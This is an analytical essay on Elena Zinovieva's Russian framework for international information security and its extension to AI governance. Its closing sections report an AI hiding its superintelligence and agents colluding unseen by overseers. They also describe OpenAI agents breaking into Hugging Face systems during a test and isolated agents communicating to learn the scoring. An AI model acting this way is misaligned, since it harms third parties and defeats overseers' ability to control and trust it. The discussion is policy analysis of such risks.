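BRICS has no treaty on international information security, but it is useful to Russia for its votes and common positions. Zinovieva and Ignatov (2024), in *The Role of Brics in The International ICT Security Regime*, compared the strategies and UN voting of the five original members. All five wanted sovereignty over their ICTs and were worried about extremism and terrorism online. Russia, India and China treated ICT security as a priority, while Brazil and South Africa cared more about access to technology and closing the digital divide. Zinovieva and Ignatov still rate the group as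 highly effective because it forms a common position and supports it at the UN. This is a modest test, since governments can vote together without changing what they do online.

### The 2015 agreement between Russia and China

Russia and China signed their agreement on international information security on 8 May 2015. Zinovieva's 2016 article lists the threats they agreed on: the use of ICTs for terrorism and crime, for interference in internal affairs, for undermining sovereignty and political or economic stability, and for inciting ethnic or religious hatred. These categories are broad, and a foreign broadcast could fall under several of them.

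The two governments promised not to carry out computer attacks on each other and to help each other protect their information resources. They also agreed to share information, set up channels for responding to threats and work together on international rules. Fatykhov says that Russia's agreements with India and South Africa contain similar commitments not to interfere and not to use cyberattacks as a tool of foreign policy.

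The agreement between Russia and China provides for no inspectors, court or penalties to enforce the promise, and leaves disputes to consultation between the parties. In May 2022 the Israeli security company Check Point reported that hackers it linked to China had targeted research institutes belonging to Rostec, Russia's state defence conglomerate. If Check Point was right, China broke at least the spirit of the agreement. Russia did not raise a public dispute over it. Both governments still gain from the agreement, which commits them to a common position at the UN. Zinovieva also thought that bilateral agreements could build the trust needed for wider negotiations, but Russia and China already agreed on the main issues.

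### Russia and the United States

Russia's agreements with the United States have a history of breaking down. At Lough Erne in 2013, Vladimir Putin and Barack Obama recognised military-political, criminal and terrorist threats from ICTs, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. They set up direct lines of communication and exchanges between their computer emergency teams. Washington suspended the two countries' working group after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but Obama used the direct line in October 2016 to contact Moscow about the hacking of American political institutions. Zinovieva regards this as an important precedent. The line let the two governments talk during the dispute but did not resolve it.

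A second thaw followed Putin's meeting with Joe Biden in Geneva in June 2021. Experts from the two security councils held four rounds of talks that year, and the United States passed on material about the criminal groups Evil Corp, TrickBot and REvil. The two countries also jointly sponsored a draft resolution at the UN, which attracted a record 107 co-sponsors and passed in committee by consensus. Zinovieva and Alexander Zinchenko, a colleague at MGIMO's research centre, called this a significant step forward and hoped that the OEWG might produce a binding document. The resolution, however, only noted that states might develop further binding obligations if appropriate. ICT4Peace's *Cyber Security at UNGA’s First Committee 2021* (2021) described the text as a merger of two competing resolutions and the result as "an appearance of harmony".

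The improvement in US-Russian relations lasted about nine months. In NAMIB's *Interview by acting director of the department of international information security* (2022), the Russian diplomat Artur Lyukmanov said the United States had unilaterally ended the expert group in March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Zinovieva's essay, written about a year later, calls new bilateral agreements "rather unlikely in the foreseeable future". She recommends keeping existing channels open, using the UN for official contact and relying on academics and businesses for informal contact. This is the more realistic part of her recent work. Oleg Khramov of the Russian Security Council has since offered to resume cooperation if Washington reciprocates, according to TASS's *Russia ready to resume cooperation with US on cybersecurity*. He proposed building on a 1999 treaty on mutual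 legal assistance, which covers criminal cases and does not limit what the two states do to each other.

### Control of internet names

Zinovieva's most specific forecasts concern ICANN, the non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Her 2016 article uses regime theory to explain ICANN's origin. The US government at first left the new network to engineers because it did not know how to govern it. Businesses then demanded trademark protection, and other governments wanted to take part in decisions. The US government responded in 1998 by giving the coordinating role to a private body supervised by the US Commerce Department, which kept that role away from intergovernmental organisations.

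Zinovieva thought it highly likely that, at a UN summit on the information society in 2020, the United States would give up its leading position, and that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could take over. No such summit took place; the General Assembly had decided in December 2015 to hold its next high-level review in 2025. According to Fatykhov, in the 2021 monograph she hoped instead that accumulated disputes might force the United States to yield at the 2025 meeting. Fatykhov doubted this because tension between the United States and China was growing.

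Fatykhov was right. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed its review, made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and left the domain name system with ICANN. The forum hosts discussions and has no power over domain names or IP addresses.

Zinovieva's 2016 article was more accurate in suggesting that Washington might end the Commerce Department's oversight of ICANN to avoid handing ICANN's functions to the International Telecommunication Union, and that the United States would keep its influence through its companies and the root servers on its territory. The department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, although the department had announced its plan to give up oversight two years earlier. ICANN remains subject to American law, which is still Russia's main complaint. However, when Ukraine asked ICANN in late February 2022 to revoke Russia's .ru domain, ICANN refused.

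### Objections to a binding treaty

Western governments argue that technology would soon make a treaty obsolete, and that existing international law already applies to cyberspace. Zinovieva replies that voluntary norms are too weak for threats that are growing in number and danger, and that states can revise the rules as technology changes. She is less opposed to the argument about existing law. In 2016 she wrote that humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, could cover hospitals' computer systems, and she cited a proposal by Russian and American experts to give protected systems distinctive markings. She also recognised that this would be difficult because most critical systems serve both civilian and military users. She reports that Moscow officially objected to the Tallinn Manual because it allowed for the militarisation of the information space, so she was more open than her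 government to applying existing law.

Western states questioned the need for another cybercrime treaty when the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 already existed. Zinovieva objects that the convention disregards sovereignty. Her objection has merit for one provision, which allows investigators to obtain data stored in another country without that country's permission if someone with lawful authority over the data consents.

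Russia's own conduct is a more serious problem for her case. Stradner (2022), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, accuses Moscow of using the UN for its own ends while showing "blatant disregard for international law". On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, hackers cut the power in western Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others, including NotPetya.

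Zinovieva responds that such accusations are mostly unsubstantiated. Russia wants "legal attribution", meaning proof to a legal standard, which she thinks would increase trust between states. The demand is reasonable in principle, and no court has tested the evidence against the six officers. But an indictment that names individuals and describes their actions is much more than a political accusation, and Russia has not let the officers stand trial.

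She is also less strict about attacks on Russia. She and Zinchenko cite the Russian computer incident centre's finding that most attacks on Russian infrastructure in 2020 came from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Those countries host many servers, which attackers anywhere can rent or hijack. The 2015 experts' report, which Russia supported, warns that the apparent origin of an attack may not be enough to attribute it to a state.

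American operations are better documented. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov cite General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, who said in June 2022 that the United States had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. This supports Zinovieva's view that the great powers need rules, but also suggests that both would be reluctant to accept a complete ban. In her essay she observes that the major cyber powers have avoided a large-scale clash, and infers that they treat cyber weapons as a "red line". If so, fear of escalation has restrained them without a convention, though it has not protected Ukraine.

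## How the framework is applied to artificial intelligence

Zinovieva treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a new instrument in the contest between states that her earlier work describes. Her fullest text on it is the 2023 report on digital technology and AI in diplomacy, which she edited and partly wrote. She alone wrote the introduction and the section on information security and internet governance. She wrote the section on AI as a tool for diplomats with Anna Sytnik and Tatiana Isaeva, and the conclusion with Roman Reinhardt. The report's most developed arguments about AI, on who profits from data and how models acquire values, are in the section on AI regulation, which was written by Sytnik, Anna Abramova and Alexandra Ulanova, not Zinovieva.

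### Military use, manipulation and dependence

Zinovieva writes that digital technology is now a source of military leadership, economic growth and prestige, as nuclear technology was in the twentieth century. She mentions lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. She concludes that AI is becoming an important component of strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first.

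Zinovieva doesn't explain how AI would upset that condition. One familiar argument is that better analysis of satellite and sonar data could reveal where a country hides its missiles and submarines. Its government might then feel pressure to fire early for fear of losing them. Automated warning systems could also leave leaders less time to check a false alarm. Either would fit her worry about digital disputes turning into war.

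AI also affects what Zinovieva calls the information-psychological component. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova point out that generative AI can produce convincing text, images and video from scratch and at any scale, and that chatbots already compete with search engines and Wikipedia by giving short summaries. A company that trains a popular chatbot may therefore influence what people believe without running a propaganda campaign.

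Zinovieva's remaining concern is that some countries could use their technological dominance to put pressure on developing ones that depend on foreign technology. In the conclusion, she and Reinhardt accuse the United States of using its lead in generative AI to undermine an international order based on sovereignty. They say that Washington wants an "imperial order" in which a narrow circle of states makes the rules, and they give the Global Partnership on AI as an example. But the partnership has grown to 46 participating countries, including Brazil and India, according to a comparison of the BRICS members' AI policies by Alexander Ignatov (2026), Zinovieva's co-author on BRICS.

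The concern about dependence is better founded for Russia itself. Ignatov describes Russian computing centres as critically dependent on imported equipment. Shitkov, in a 2025 article on AI and big data, reports that only 3 per cent of the open data for training language models was in Russian in 2023, against 57 per cent in English and 6 per cent in Chinese. But he also names China and the United States as the leaders in such models, so a country can succeed even if little of the data is in its language, and chips and money probably matter more. Ignatov cites a 2024 text by Zinovieva and Shitkov for the view that a state can't separate the challenges and opportunities of AI from its digital sovereignty.

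### Data colonialism

Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova begin their argument about data with how developers train language models. A model learns to predict the next word in a text. To do this well, it has to interpret all the text before it, which requires a rich picture of the world and therefore a great deal of data. Rich countries and large companies hold most of the resources. The more users a company attracts, the more data it can extract from their behaviour, which helps it improve its products and attract more users. Companies in the global North also hire people in the South as cheap labour to label data. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova call the result "digital colonialism" or "data colonialism", and note that Russia warned of similar unequal relations in its 2023 draft of a UN convention.

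Good evidence supports the part about labour. In January 2023 the American magazine *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label violent and abusive text. The part about users is weaker, since developers trained the early chatbots mostly on text from the public web, which they could collect without having any users.

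Zinovieva took up the idea of "data neo-colonialism" herself in an autumn 2024 essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, describing it as the work of a few large Western companies that resist competition and restrict the transfer of technology. But if the problem is that a foreign company takes a country's data and keeps the profit, whether the company is Western shouldn't matter. Her definition leaves out Chinese companies, even though Ignatov finds that China is the only BRICS member present in almost all its partners' AI markets.

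### Whose values a model learns

The other argument concerns training by human feedback. After a model has learned to predict text, people rate or compare its answers, and the developer trains it further to give the kind they prefer. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova infer that this second phase depends on the worldview of the country or region where the developer works. They think it very likely that ChatGPT and Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, could explain the trade war between China and the United States differently. If so, AI would help split the internet into national segments with different accounts of the world.

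They did not test this, but later research supports much of it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and found that models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe several thousand political figures in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) and found that Western and non-Western models' assessments of some figures differed.

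Neither result shows that the raters' nationality is the cause. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed the company's written instructions. Chinese developers must follow rules that require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and they also train on different texts. The section's passage on cheap labour weakens its argument about feedback, because if companies send the rating work abroad, the raters often don't share the worldview of the developer's country. Models do differ by country, but probably more because of the people who choose the training data and write the instructions than because of the raters.

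### AI as a tool for diplomats

Zinovieva is more hopeful about AI in diplomats' daily work. Zinovieva, Sytnik and Isaeva report that Russia's foreign ministry already uses AI to screen visa applications and that Chinese diplomats use it to work through scenarios. IBM has built an assistant for trade negotiators that answers questions about tariffs and rules of origin. The three researchers expect generative AI to summarise documents, draft press releases, prepare files for negotiations and suggest how the other side might respond.

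They also warn that a model may rely on an unverified source or invent facts when it lacks data, and that confidential material may leak. A model's text may be grammatically perfect but breach protocol or get relations between two countries wrong. They recommend training models on data the developers control and having an expert check every output. They doubt that AI will replace diplomats, but think the first states to adopt it will gain an advantage and better protect their digital sovereignty.

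They suggest that diplomats use AI to analyse social media comments, gauge public mood and adapt their strategy to it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, because the Russian government would see a foreign government that studied Russian opinion in this way, and shaped its messages accordingly, as a threat to information security. They don't say where legitimate diplomacy would end.

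### The Global Digital Compact

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The compact is non-binding and covers AI, social media, internet governance and the digital divide. In her article on cyber-diplomacy, finished in 2022, Zinovieva had already written that the project would strengthen the Western technology giants by putting unenforceable rules for business in place of rules for states.

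In a more detailed 2024 essay, Zinovieva objects that the Compact gives companies and civil society almost the same standing as governments, relies on a Western reading of human rights and neglects sovereignty. She argues that organisations from the global South often need Western money to take part in such forums, so opening them to everyone favours the West. She also counts 35 uses of "gender" and 4 of "sovereignty", but her count covers the whole Pact, including chapters on peace and development, so it is poor evidence of bias in the part on technology.

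She approves of many of the Compact's provisions on AI, including the labelling of AI-generated content and plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova report that Russia considers supranational bodies to oversee AI inadmissible, but the panel and the dialogue don't conflict with this position because neither has supervisory powers.

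The vote is a problem for her claim that the Compact mainly serves the global North. Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs, and six other countries supported it. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved not to consider the amendment. The motion received 143 votes, and the Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote. Zinovieva mistakenly writes that the 143 states voted for the Pact itself. She says the South supported the Pact because it wanted help with the digital divide and did not want the whole Pact to fail. Both reasons are plausible, and they suggest that most of these governments cared more about access to technology than about the wording on sovereignty.

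The Compact also has defenders in Moscow. According to MGIMO AI Centre's *Business Programme of the Global Digital Forum 2025 Held in Nizhny Novgorod*, Abramova, who directs the centre and co-wrote the 2023 section on regulation, called it "a vital first step" towards scientific consensus on AI. In the West, the policy analyst Anda Bologa, in *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, gave it qualified support as a roadmap for narrowing the digital divide and advancing AI ethics. Her fear that authoritarian governments would take control of its mechanisms was almost the reverse of Zinovieva's. The practical case for including companies is that they build the models and run most of the networks, so governments can't write workable rules without them. Zinovieva accepted part of this in 2023, when she wrote that broad membership makes the UN's Internet Governance Forum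 more inclusive but makes decisions harder to reach.

### BRICS as an alternative

Zinovieva would prefer developing countries to set out their position through BRICS, which she and Ignatov rated highly as a forum on ICT security. According to *Elena Zinovieva*, a Russian International Affairs Council page that briefly summarizes her articles, she also thinks the group's expansion offers new opportunities to spread digital solutions across the global South.

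In 2025, under Brazil's presidency, BRICS leaders issued a statement on the governance of AI, the kind of text Zinovieva had hoped the group would produce. Ignatov summarises it as affirming every state's right to benefit from AI and treating digital sovereignty as a priority.

But Ignatov's comparison of the ten members casts doubt on what will follow. Every member except China has trouble securing the hardware for data centres, and all lack specialists to some degree. Most look to the West for help. The United Arab Emirates has joined the group of friends of the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative on AI rules. Indonesia has agreed that American companies may transfer its citizens' data to the United States. India works on AI with the United States, France and Japan. Ignatov thinks that only China can offer a real alternative to Western partnerships, because Russia and India can't match its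 investment. He warns that the group may miss its chance to form a common position.

His earlier assessment with Zinovieva therefore seems too generous when applied to AI. Governments can vote for sovereignty at the UN without spending anything, but they need chips and electricity to run a data centre. For most members, a sovereign AI policy would in practice mean choosing between American and Chinese suppliers.

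### Deepfakes and international law

Russia's foreign ministry has extended the concept to AI in much the same way as Zinovieva. On 26 November 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti reported remarks by Ernest Chernukhin, deputy director of the ministry's department of international information security. He said that international law should regulate AI and protect people against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made forgeries of someone's face or voice, but that no such regulation exists yet. He was referring to deepfakes of Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, and Maria Zakharova, the ministry's spokeswoman, which he blamed on the West and said could have very dangerous consequences.

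Deepfakes support the Russian concept better than most of its examples do. A forged video of a foreign minister announcing an attack could cause a crisis without any hacking. The offence is also easier to define than information that harms a society's "spiritual" foundations, because whether the minister said the words is a question of fact. States could agree not to impersonate each other's officials without giving any government new power over political opinion. A general ban on false AI content would revive the dispute over censorship, since someone would have to decide what was false and whether satire counted. In the remarks Vesti quoted, Chernukhin did not say whether he wanted the narrower agreement or the general ban.

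### Systems that act against their makers' intentions

In all these cases, somebody uses AI for a purpose. Zinovieva does not discuss AI systems that act against their makers' intentions in her 2024 essay on the Compact or in her parts of the 2023 report (the introduction, the information security section, the joint section on diplomacy and the joint conclusion). She comes closest when she and her co-authors warn that models produce made-up facts, which they treat as a fault that an expert can catch. Her doctoral student Daniil Dresvyanin (2025), in *От Big Data к Big Power*, calls AI a challenge to the idea of human control over history, but he is writing about the uncontrolled distribution of power through AI.

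Others in the same circles have also addressed artificial intelligence. PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) describes a seminar that the think tank held with MGIMO. The speaker, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the think tank's advisory board, said that an AI system that had surpassed human intelligence might hide the fact. She said it could then improve itself repeatedly, and that by the time people noticed, it might be too late to intervene. She added that nobody had yet solved the problem of aligning AI with human values.

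Some of the discussion fitted the triad well. When a student asked about terrorists using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, Tseshkovskaya agreed that easier access made abuse more likely. Another student asked whether several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could keep one another in check. Tseshkovskaya cited the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that agents might detect one another's hidden goals and cooperate without the humans in charge noticing.

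Her scenario of a hidden superintelligence remains speculative, but a more modest loss of control has already happened. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

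This analysis of the incident is inferred from Zinovieva's definitions and is not her own. The triad classifies threats by the actor's aim. No government ordered the intrusion, no terrorist group wanted to frighten anyone, and no criminal stood to gain. The incident therefore fits none of the three categories, although the victim suffered the kind of break-in that all three cover.

The incident is closer to an accident, like the system failures and human errors that Zinovieva mentions outside the triad, but a faulty software update does not choose a target or get past the target's defences. Her view that companies are a growing source of threats would let her name OpenAI as the source, but it would not establish the hostile aim that the triad requires. A duty on states to make companies test such systems safely would suit the case better, because it would apply regardless of intent.

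The incident is also relevant to Zinovieva's fear of escalation. The complexity of an attack has been one clue that a state was behind it, but that clue becomes less reliable if AI agents can carry out a coordinated intrusion that nobody ordered. A government that found such agents in its power grid during a crisis could easily blame a rival.
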